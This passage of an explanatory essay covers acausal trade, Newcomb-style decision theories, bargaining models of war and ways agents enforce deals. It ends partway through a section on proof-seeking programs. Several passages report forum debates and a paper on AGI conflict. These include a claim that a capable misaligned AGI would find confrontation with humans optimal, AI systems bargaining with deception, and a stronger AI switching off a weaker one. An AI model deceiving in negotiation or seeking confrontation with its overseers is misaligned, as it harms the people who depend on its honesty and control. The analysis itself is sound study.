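# Acausal trade and cooperation between agents with different preferences

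## The question and the ideas it rests on

Agents that want different things can fight, strike a deal, or come to pursue a common goal. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot affect or contact each other. Each infers what the other wants and how it is likely to choose, and does something for the other because it expects the other to return the favour for the same reason. The idea is speculative. According to *Acausal trade* on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, it came out of attempts to justify cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a well-known puzzle in game theory. In July 2018, a short exchange on the forum tied acausal trade to a much broader claim, that very intelligent agents with different preferences may be rare.

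### The 2018 exchange

The exchange began with a puzzle in *Two agents can have the same source code* (Skalse, 2018). Skalse imagined two copies of an agent in the same environment, with a goal like "gain resources". Each copy gathers resources for itself, so the two push the world in different directions. Skalse defined a utility function as a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, and counted an agent as optimising that function if it pushes its surroundings toward states with higher numbers. By this definition, the copies optimise different utility functions even though they run the same program.

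Several commenters traced the effect to the word "me". Robert Miles pointed out that the program contains an instruction like "maximise the resources that I control", which assigns no values to outcomes until somebody specifies who "I" is. Another commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of Alice, who wants dollars in her wallet, and her clone Bob, who wants dollars in his. They fight over dollars because Bob's goal refers to his own wallet, not Alice's. Two copies that wanted as many trees as possible, anywhere and under anyone's control, would have no reason to fight.

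The commenter cousin_it thought such conflicts could arise only between agents that were not very smart. In this view, a very smart agent would rewrite itself at startup, before observing anything. Its new utility function would be a weighted sum of the selfish utility functions of all the copies, with each weighted by the agent's prior probability of being that copy.

Skalse agreed and then generalised, writing that agents with different preferences have an incentive to cooperate if they would lose less by enforcing cooperation than by fighting. The loss from enforcement is the total resources the parties use to make sure that everyone keeps the deal, including by checking, monitoring and punishing. The loss from conflict is what they together lose by fighting, compared with reaching the same expected division peacefully. Skalse added that acausal trade might make enforcement take very few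 resources, if the agents used it to settle on a single utility function that they would all maximise. Since none of this depends on the agents being copies, the same argument would imply that two very intelligent agents are unlikely in general to have different utility functions.

Readers can accept that last step and conclude that intelligence brings agents to common goals and that lasting differences are a sign that something got in the way, or they can take it as a sign that the argument proves too much. Anyone who finds it absurd that intelligence alone should make differences of preference disappear has a reason to look for the faulty step. Skalse did not say which reading to prefer. The wording also leaves open whether the rarity concerns original preferences (what an agent valued before any deal) or operative preferences (what it pursues after one). Two agents that adopt a shared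 utility function have the same operative preferences, however much their original preferences differed.

cousin_it did not accept the generalisation. Agents with identical source code reason identically until they observe something, so their agreement "barely feels like trade at all". Acausal trade between agents with different source code was another matter, one that cousin_it said nobody could even formalise yet. Chris van Merwijk doubted the argument even for copies. Some agents cannot alter their own code without first observing the world, some do not know that they have copies, and for many plausible designs a new utility function would require a significant change of architecture. (Van Merwijk's example was two human sociopaths trying to adopt the average of their desires.) cousin_it replied that the claim was mostly about idealised agents. So the case for copies is fairly strong if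 one grants the idealisation, and Skalse's broader claim depends on getting from copies to strangers.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Agents that would both gain from a deal may still fail to keep it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008), and the first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

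| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the second player cooperates, the first gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. The second player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

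An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. Mutual defection fails this test because mutual cooperation is better for both. The other three outcomes pass, including the two in which one player gets everything, so Pareto optimality does not guarantee fairness. Tossing a coin to decide who gets the 5 would not improve on mutual cooperation, since it gives each player only 2.5 on average.

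The numbers are utilities, and they already include whatever concern a player has for the other. Yudkowsky thought the usual story of two prisoners hides this, because most people do care somewhat about a partner in the next cell. In his version, humanity plays against an agent that wants only paperclips. They compete for a substance that cures a fatal disease and can also be made into paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and yields two paperclips, while mutual defection saves one billion and yields one. If only one side defects, it gets three billion lives or three paperclips, and the other side gets nothing. Although the two share no values and have no sympathy for each other, both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A complete difference in preferences therefore does not remove the gain from a deal, but the players have no way to hold each other to one.

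### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Skalse's two copies could play this game against each other. Philosophers have long discussed that case as a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, players who think alike and know it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, one twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates too, but it does not cause the other to cooperate. Decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence gives a player any reason to cooperate.

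Newcomb's problem isolates the disagreement. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent can take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has already made her prediction and left.

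Under both standard theories, an agent should maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. In effect, it chooses the act that would be the best news. If it takes one box, it has a 99% chance of getting the million, which is worth $990,000 on average. If it takes both, it has a 1% chance of getting $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of getting $1,000, which is worth $11,000 on average, so it takes one box.

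An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an act only by what it would cause. The money is already in box B or it isn't, so the agent can no longer influence the probability p that the box is full. Taking only box B is worth p times $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrationality. Some of them concede that a rational person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box remains irrational. This concession is important for agents that can modify themselves.

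The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem, as Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. In his version, each prisoner can take or leave a thousand dollars, and gets a million if the other prisoner leaves the thousand. The other prisoner's choice plays the role of the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Let r be the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. By evidential reasoning, a prisoner should leave the small prize whenever the estimated chance that the two choices match, averaged over the prisoner's two options, exceeds (1 + r)/2. For a thousand and a million, this threshold is 0.5005, so the prisoners need not resemble each other closely.

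In the matrix above, defecting gains a player 2 whatever the other does, and the other's cooperation is worth 3, so r is 2/3 and the same formula gives a threshold of 5/6, or about 83%. How alike two agents must be before an evidential reasoner cooperates therefore depends heavily on the gain from defecting relative to the value of the other's cooperation. Lewis was a causal decision theorist and thought it rational to defect however alike the prisoners were.

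Evidential reasoning also has an awkward consequence. Suppose smoking were harmless, but a lesion caused both a love of smoking and cancer. A straightforward evidential agent would refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though refusing would not lower its risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's predictor differs from the lesion because she models the agent's reasoning, and her prediction depends on what that reasoning concludes. Acausal trade must rest on this stronger kind of dependence to persuade anyone who finds the refusal to smoke silly.

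Updateless decision theory differs from both standard theories in how it uses observations. A policy is a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines an updateless agent as one that follows the policy that looks best by its prior beliefs, those it held before it observed anything. The agent keeps to that policy even when an observation favours another act.

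In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the updateless agent and the evidential agent both take one box. They differ when box B is transparent too, and the predictor fills it if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the causal agent sees both boxes full, it takes both. So does the evidential agent, because it can already see what is in box B and its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. The updateless agent instead compares how much each policy is worth before it sees the boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, a policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth about $990,000 and a policy of taking it is worth about $11,000, so the updateless agent leaves the $1,000.

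The same choice looks less perverse in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares treat as equivalent. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival, but has no way to collect the money. Causal and evidential agents would not pay once safely in the city. They know this, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. An agent that sticks to the best policy it could have chosen in advance would pay, and therefore gets the lift. Nobody has to enforce the deal, but it does depend on the driver's ability to detect lies.

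Yudkowsky and Soares add that causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 if they could, and they see little sense in a theory of rationality that its own followers would pay to escape. Some causal theorists accept this inconsistency. Even a causal agent has reason to rewrite itself for future dilemmas, but not for one in which the predictor has already made her prediction. A causal agent that improves itself therefore need not become updateless in every case.

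An updateless agent may also pay for a benefit it never receives. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that first described the updateless approach, works through a case called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. The updateless agent pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). cousin_it's copies do something similar when they commit to a common goal before learning which copy they are.

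All of this assumes that an agent can work out how other agents' choices depend on its own. Wei Dai supposed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this, and called the underlying question an open problem. Eight years later, Yudkowsky and Soares still had no general method for discovering such dependencies, and thought this was perhaps the largest open problem for their own theory, which is closely related to Dai's. The problem is mild for exact copies, because the same program given the same input produces the same output, but it is severe for agents with different programs. This helps explain why cousin_it predicted agreement only between copies.

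## When enforcing a deal costs less than fighting

Skalse's first claim is that agents have a reason to cooperate when they would lose less by enforcing a deal than by fighting. This doesn't require the agents to be copies of each other or to use an unusual decision theory, so it could apply to states, companies or people in ordinary contact. Political scientists have studied a similar claim for decades. War destroys things that both sides value, so rational leaders should be able to agree beforehand to divide things roughly as a war would, and keep what it would have destroyed. The usual explanations of why leaders sometimes fight anyway also explain how Skalse's claim could fail.

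### The cost inequality

Fearon (1995) modeled the puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two states, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A a share cA of the prize and B a share cB. War is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A peaceful settlement that gives A a share x is better than war for A if x is above p − cA, and better for B if x is below p + cB. Fearon called the interval between these limits the bargaining range, which is never empty because war costs both sides something.

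In Fearon's example, two parties can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight over it, with an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

Deals in this model cost nothing to enforce. Suppose instead that A has to spend eA, and B has to spend eB, to make sure that both keep the deal. A then accepts a share x if

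x − eA ≥ p − cA,

and B accepts if

1 − x − eB ≥ 1 − p − cB.

So A needs x to be at least p − cA + eA, and B will let x rise to at most p + cB − eB. A share that suits both exists exactly when A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum. The p on each side cancels, which leaves

eA + eB ≤ cA + cB.

This formula expresses Skalse's claim, with the enforcement cost on the left and the conflict cost on the right. The odds of victory affect how much each party gets, but not whether an acceptable division exists. Who bears the enforcement cost doesn't affect that either, because a party that bears more of it can take a larger share in return.

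Suppose that in the $100 example, enforcement costs A $5 and B $10. A now needs at least $35 and B needs at least $40, so A's share can be anything from $35 to $60. The width of this range, $25, is the conflict cost of $40 minus the total enforcement cost of $15. If enforcement instead costs each party $25, each needs at least $55, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

The formula assumes that the parties can make payments beyond the prize. If B bore nearly all the enforcement cost, even the whole prize might not compensate it, and A would have to add something of its own. The costs are also relative to what is at stake. As Fearon points out, two states that see little to gain from beating each other have a high cost of war in this sense, even if neither expects much damage.

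Fearon also assumed that neither side likes gambling. A party that dislikes risk prefers half the prize to an even chance of all of it, so it has a reason to settle even if war would waste nothing. A party that enjoys risk is harder to satisfy with a fixed share.

An enforced deal is possible only if the inequality holds. If it fails, every possible division would leave at least one party preferring to fight. When it holds, acceptable divisions exist, but the parties may still fail to reach a deal because they don't know which divisions are acceptable or disagree about which of them to choose. If the parties have no way to enforce a deal, the enforcement cost is effectively infinite, and the inequality fails however terrible the war would be.

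Some kinds of enforcement also have to go on forever. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) models two states that spend part of their resources on arms in every period to deter each other. War would permanently destroy a fraction d of their resources, but the winner could stop spending on arms. If the states care about the future almost as much as the present, at least one of them prefers war whenever d is smaller than the share of their joint resources spent on deterrence. For example, if deterrence takes 15% every year and a war would permanently destroy 10%, war leaves more to consume on average. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. This is the reverse of Skalse's inequality, because enforcing peace with arms costs more than fighting.

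Peace between very different groups is common, even where no state enforces it. Leeson, in *Cooperation and Conflict*, cites a count of 45 ethnic groups in the fourteen former Soviet republics other than Russia. Only two of those groups experienced violent conflict in the early 1990s. Low enforcement costs could explain this, but so could high costs of fighting.

### Private information and bluffing

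The parties in the $100 example agree that each has an even chance of winning. If each were certain of winning, each would value fighting at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. Fearon argued that fully rational agents with the same information would make the same estimate, so the disagreement must come from something only one side knows. But both sides would gain by pooling what they know, since that would reveal deals they both prefer to war. A full explanation therefore also needs a reason for them to keep secrets or lie.

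Two sides may risk war even when both would prefer a peaceful deal, because each wants good terms as well as peace. Suppose A and B are dividing $100. A demands a share, and B must either accept or fight for the whole sum. Each has an even chance of winning, and fighting would cost A $10. It would cost B either $10 or $40, which A considers equally likely. B will accept any demand up to $60 if its cost is $10, and up to $90 if its cost is $40. A is certain to get $60 if it demands $60. If it demands $90, it is equally likely to get $90 or a war worth $40 to it, for an average of $65. So A demands $90 and runs a 50% risk of war, although there are peaceful divisions that both would prefer to war whatever B's cost is. Fearon proved that under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war as long as A's own costs are not too high.

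A would learn nothing by asking B about its costs. B would answer "$10" in either case to get the smaller demand, and A knows this, so it would ignore the answer. A signal can inform A only if it is too expensive for a bluffer to send. Mobilising an army is such a signal, but it also makes war more likely.

In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but it could not use that knowledge to get a better offer. As Fearon explains, the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the quality of their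 forces, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances of winning.

Better information would often help. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) analyses a standoff in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will concede before disaster strikes. It proves that, in this model, more accurate information raises both the probability of peace and the parties' expected welfare. The theorem doesn't show that rivals would share such information, and they may still have reasons to withhold it.

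Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that private information and a motive to bluff are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. When A demands $90, for example, A takes the same gamble whatever B's costs are, and war follows only if A is unlucky.

Powell thought that political scientists had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. In the standard models, two sides that know everything about each other never fight, so learning should bring them closer to peace. But Britain moved toward war in 1939 as it became more certain of Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him. Ignorance also doesn't easily explain long civil wars. After a few years, the fighters usually know a lot about each other's strength and resolve,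 yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

### Deals that the parties cannot commit to

Fearon illustrated the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The threat to stop cooperating after a betrayal, which sustains many deals, doesn't work here because the betrayed gunslinger would be dead.

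States face this problem when attacking first gives a large advantage. In the example of the $100 prize and a cost of $20 each, suppose that whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.8. A surprise attack is now worth $60 (80% of $100, minus $20). A peaceful division would have to give each side at least $60 to remove the temptation, but there is only $100 to share. Both would still prefer $50 each to attacking at the same moment, which would be worth $30 to each. In general, no division can keep the peace without enforcement if A's chance of winning is higher when A attacks first than when B does by more than cA + cB. Enforcement that made surprise attacks impossible would be worth up to $40 to the two sides together.

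Fearon doubted that this problem often causes wars by itself, since European states had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thought preventive war was more common. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack now to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear that the rival will attack. The rising state would promise to be generous, but it will have a reason to break that promise once it is strong. In Powell's version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both sides are patient enough, the declining state attacks whenever Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

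Neither side in this model has any secrets, and their motives never change. Making them better informed or more intelligent would help only if it also gave the rising state a way to make binding promises about its future behavior.

Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes, such as a throne or a holy site, could cause a war in principle, but he doubted that they often do. The parties can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to each side, and war gives it to A with probability p but destroys a fraction d of its value. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A, while a lottery with the same odds is worth p. B gains from the lottery in the same way, so both sides always have a better option than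 war. But the loser of the lottery may fight for the prize instead of giving it up.

Wei Dai described such a case in 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, in reply to the claim that war happens only when the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win. Suppose countries A and B both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, and that war would cost each of them $1 trillion. If they could enforce agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die, let A take over B on nine of the ten faces, and save $1 trillion each. Without enforcement, A would attack anyway after losing the roll. A would then take over B with probability 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99, and B's chance of remaining independent would fall from 10% to 1%.

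The calculation assumes that B submits if it loses the roll. If B fought instead, the two would have the war that the die was meant to replace. The calculation also assumes that B is worth more than about $1.11 trillion to A, because otherwise a 90% chance of conquest would not repay the cost of attacking.

Dai considered another deal, in which B lets A take over for certain and is compensated for the 10% chance it gives up. That fails too, because A can seize the compensation once it is in control. Both deals would work if A could bind itself to them. A peaceful settlement saves $2 trillion, so the countries should together be willing to pay up to that much for a way to bind A.

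### Whether sufficiently rational agents ever fight

Two years before Dai's example, LessWrong users debated whether very capable agents would have such problems at all. In the comments on cousin_it's post about cooperation between AI systems, one user thought any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, because neither could verify what the other wanted. An agent could offer its source code as proof, but the code could be fake.

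cousin_it took the opposite view. War wastes resources, and the only reason for it is that the two sides expect different outcomes, so at least one of them has mistaken beliefs that harm it. Sufficiently rational agents would agree on how a war would probably go and divide resources in that proportion. Another commenter objected that this passed over both private information and commitment, the two mechanisms that Fearon found most plausible.

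cousin_it answered that two agents on the brink of war could choose a cheaper procedure that predicts its outcome, such as a simulated war or a war in 1% of the universe, and commit in advance to accept the result. The commenter suspected that this only moved the problem back a step. If agents know so little about each other that they sometimes fight instead of bargaining, they might also sometimes fight instead of agreeing to exchange information. The commenter suggested settling the matter with a model in which players could agree to reveal information before they bargained, but nobody in the discussion built one.

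Another participant thought cousin_it's view sounded like the claim that rational players never defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they can talk to each other. Others agreed that talk is not enough, since the players also need commitments they can verify. cousin_it replied that "sufficiently rational" was a high standard, closer to a mathematical ideal than to human beings, and that agents who met it should be able to commit themselves in advance. That answer makes the claim easier to defend but narrower. Agents who can always bind themselves have no commitment problem by definition, so we can learn little from the debate about intelligent agents who lack this ability.

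Agents can also disagree about the odds because they started with different prior beliefs. cousin_it thought that agents could feasibly share all their information and treat any remaining disagreement as a difference in values. An agent that gives heads a 90% chance makes the same choices as one that gives it a 50% chance but cares nine times as much about what happens if the coin lands heads. If each side is sure it would win a war, they can agree to let a simulated war decide, since each expects to get the whole prize without suffering the losses of a real one. A critic doubted that this approach would work in complicated cases, and noted that it requires knowing the other agent's utility function.

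Secret advantages are harder to account for. If A has a hidden weapon, a simulated war will predict the real one only if A includes the weapon in the simulation, where B may learn about it. A small real war has the same problem. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a forum essay, describes a party that believes it has a technological advantage but cannot use it on a small scale without giving its adversaries a chance to learn and respond. Such a party may prefer to use the advantage all at once.

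cousin_it proposed that B could first commit to giving A a larger share if an agreed check confirmed the advantage, and only then would A reveal it. The replies raised several difficulties:

- Merely learning that A has an advantage may help B to counter it.
- The advantage might itself be a way to cheat on commitments.
- B might have to expose its own source code, and therefore its own secrets, to prove that its commitment was real.

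One commenter concluded that the two sides would need something like a neutral arbiter in control of all the relevant resources before they could start to bargain. An agent with a strong enough secret might then lose less by fighting than by bargaining. In the cost inequality, the burden of safe disclosure belongs on the enforcement side.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) later made cousin_it's proposal precise. DiGiovanni and Clifton modelled computer agents that can reveal private information on condition that the other side commits to a particular agreement. They proved that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach outcomes without a mediator that can't be improved for both sides. For example, an agent might have private information about its military strength and the design of a secret weapon. It would reveal both only if its rival commits not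 to exploit the design and to accept a lottery that matches each side's true odds of winning a war. The agents could also have copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires.

The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists if agents have these abilities, but real agents may lack them or choose a different equilibrium. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives several reasons why artificial general intelligences (AGIs) might still fight. They may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. An agent in a race may not have time to develop more transparent successors. And if the other side is a very complex civilisation, there may be no easy way to check that it has truthfully disclosed how willing it is to fight, and the only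 way to find out may be to run resource-intensive simulations of it.

The ability to make commitments can also cause conflict. Suppose each party in the $100 example commits to fighting unless it gets at least $60, expecting the other to settle for $40. Both commitments are credible but incompatible, so the parties fight and end up with $30 each on average. Each may have been rational to take the risk, given what it believed about the other. Clifton notes that agents could reduce this problem with backup commitments, such as an agreement to start a new round of bargaining if their first demands clash. But a partial improvement in the ability to commit could make matters worse by encouraging more threats.

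cousin_it's argument also relies on both sides seeing war as a loss. A purely spiteful agent might not. If A values each dollar that B loses at 50 cents, then B's $20 cost of fighting is worth $10 to A and halves A's own cost of $20. Each dollar of the prize that goes to B also costs A an extra 50 cents. Clifton considers it unlikely that an agent would find conflict completely costless, but points out that milder spite still shrinks the range of deals that both sides prefer to war.

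### Unequal power

The 2017 discussion also covered a case in which one side is much stronger. A powerful AI that shares human values meets a weaker one that wants only paperclips, like humanity's opponent in Yudkowsky's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the stronger AI could switch the other off without losing any resources, cousin_it thought it should do so. But if war would destroy an amount X of resources, the stronger AI would do better to join forces with the weaker one and spend X/2 on paperclips.

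The rule follows from the model if A is certain to win and the two sides share the savings equally. War would leave A with 1 − X and B with nothing. A deal saves X, so each side gains X/2. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, a deal leaves A with 0.9 instead of 0.8 and B with 0.1 instead of nothing. Equal sharing is an extra assumption, since the cost inequality is consistent with B getting any share from zero to X. A fights if enforcement would use up more than X, because enforcement has to come out of the same savings.

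B's share therefore depends on how much a war would hurt A, and B's suffering does not raise it. If A can win without losing anything, B can at best surrender and avoid the damage of a war. Both sides may prefer that outcome to fighting, and it counts as a deal under the inequality, but B's preferences have almost no influence over what happens to the prize.

A weak party may be unable to prevent an attack even by giving up the whole prize. Suppose that A is certain to win the $100 at a cost of $1, that war would cost B $30, and that A would have to spend $5 on monitoring B under any deal. The enforcement cost of $5 is far below the total conflict cost of $31, but A now needs at least $104 to prefer peace, which is more than the whole prize. B would be willing to pay the extra $4, but if it owns nothing else, it can't, and A attacks. So when the weak party has nothing further to offer, a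 total enforcement cost below the total conflict cost is not enough for peace. Enforcing the deal must also cost the stronger side less than fighting would.

The X/2 rule gives weak agents a reason to make war more destructive. One commenter predicted that the paperclip maximiser would build weapons and defences to raise X, and that the resulting arms race could turn into a war. cousin_it replied that the maximiser would not need to build anything, because rational agents would take a possible arms race into account when bargaining. If the maximiser had a button that could destroy half of what the other AI valued, the joint successor would care more about paperclips.

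This avoids the waste of an arms race only if each side can estimate what the other could have built and believes the other would have built it. Commenters pointed out that a weak side could fake its strength or drag out the talks while it grew stronger. The stronger side would then have the usual motive for a preventive war. cousin_it conceded that bargaining between AI systems would probably involve "all sorts of deception tactics" and that almost nothing was known about it, but still expected them to find a way to avoid war.

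*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) is more pessimistic about an AGI whose goals differ from those of humans. It concludes that without strong alignment or institutional safeguards, a sufficiently capable AGI that plans far enough ahead would find confrontation the best policy whatever humans did. The bargaining model implies the same when the stronger side would lose less by fighting and winning than by keeping a deal. The paper does not cover conflicts among several AGIs or human groups, where the strong may also have to bargain with each other. As a warning about that case, a commenter in the 2019 discussion pointed out that European powers constantly fought one another but divided Africa among themselves more or less peacefully, and the peoples they colonised got no share in the deal.

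## How agents can enforce a deal, and what it costs

Agents can enforce only terms that somebody can check. In the 2019 discussion on the Alignment Forum, Wei Dai gave the example of academics, who often aim for publications instead of the most important problems because an institution can easily keep an agreement to reward papers but has no comparable way to reward importance. Dai thought that enforcement problems usually limit human cooperation more than bargaining problems do.

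The main enforcement methods differ in what the parties have to check, how often, and what a party could gain by cheating.

| Method | What the parties must check | How often | What a cheat gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | What the other side did last time | Every round | One good round, until the other side retaliates |
| Reputation | How a partner treated others | With every new partner | One good round with each partner who hasn't heard |
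| Third-party enforcer | Whether both sides kept the terms, and whether the enforcer is honest | For as long as the deal lasts | The profit from cheating, less any penalty |
| Reading each other's programs | What the program will do, and whether it is the one that will run | Each time a program changes | Nothing if the code is genuine, and a full betrayal if it is fake |
| Merging | What the joint successor will pursue, and whether everyone has handed over everything | Once, during construction | Whatever the cheat held back, or control of the successor |

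### Repeated dealing and reputation

Parties that expect to meet again can enforce a deal by threatening to stop cooperating. Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round, they play another round with probability δ. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever.

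A player who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects now gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 2/3 or more, which means the players expect at least three rounds, counting the current one. The threat fails if the players know which round is the last, or if one betrayal disables the victim, as with Fearon's gunslingers.

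Reputation can deter cheating even between agents who will never meet again, because later partners can see a cheat's record and refuse to cooperate. This works only if they can tell whom they are dealing with. One participant in the 2019 discussion thought that software agents would find it harder than humans do to identify each other. Humans have bodies, so they have trouble hiding from governments or staying anonymous. A program that can copy itself anywhere in the world might break an agreement and escape punishment. Software agents may also have a much wider range of goals than humans, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

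Dai answered with an argument that doesn't depend on any particular mechanism. AI designers will be able to explore many more kinds of mind than evolution has. Some of those minds will be far better at coordinating than humans, and designers will look for them because coordination is a competitive advantage. A critic objected that evolution has often favoured organisms that benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. Dai replied that "cooperation" here meant cooperation backed by some mechanism that makes it mutual. That answers the critic but doesn't solve the copying problem. An agent could accept limits on copying itself to win partners, but somebody would then have to verify those limits.

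### Third-party enforcers

A third party can change the players' incentives even if they will never meet again, for example by acting for them. Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate their choice to it, but will defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 3 and defecting earns 2. If the other player doesn't, the mediator defects, so delegating earns the same as defecting. A player therefore loses nothing by delegating and may gain.

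A contract works through payments instead. If a player who defects against a cooperator has to pay the victim 2.5, the defector earns 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The victim also earns 2.5, which is more than the 2 from mutual defection. Any payment above 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, as long as the players value the payments equally.

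*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using six language models from 2024 and 2025. The models played four games of this general kind, with instructions to maximise their own points. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without any enforcement, 0.59 when they met the same partners repeatedly, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts.

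Reputation did much worse, averaging 0.32 when the models saw their partners' past actions and 0.23 when they also saw how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. In theory, the extra information should help, because it lets a model tell a player who defected to punish a cheat from one who cheated. The models may have had trouble using long histories. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

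When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the better-scoring models became more common, repetition, mediators and contracts all brought the average to at least 0.99. But their software carried out every contract and mediator's plan at no cost to the players, so the experiment measured how well the models could use an enforcer and left out the cost of enforcement. Outside a laboratory, an enforcer has to find out what happened, be strong enough to punish a cheat, and have no reason to take a bribe or seize the stakes. Meeting these requirements adds to the enforcement cost that Skalse compared with the cost of conflict.

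### Programs that recognise copies

If agents can read each other's programs, they may not need an enforcer. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and decides whether to cooperate or defect. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Researchers studied such games in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004.

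The simplest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 3 each. If one of them switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 2. So neither player can gain by switching, even though they meet only once and nobody punishes anyone afterwards.

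The same method can enforce lopsided deals. Two programs that recognise each other could follow a plan in which the first always cooperates and the second cooperates four times in five. The first player would get 2.4 on average and the second 3.4. The first player would still accept, because refusing leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 2. Tennenholtz proved more generally that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they can produce, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. Program equilibrium therefore doesn't determine which of these deals the players will choose.

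CliqueBot is also fragile. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if their source code differs by a single space, or if one is written as "if the programs differ, defect" and the other as "if they match, cooperate". The players therefore have to agree on the exact text in advance. Independent programmers would almost never write identical programs without talking to each other, even if they all wanted the same thing.

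### Programs that look for proofs

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could work out for themselves whether to cooperate with another program. Their FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

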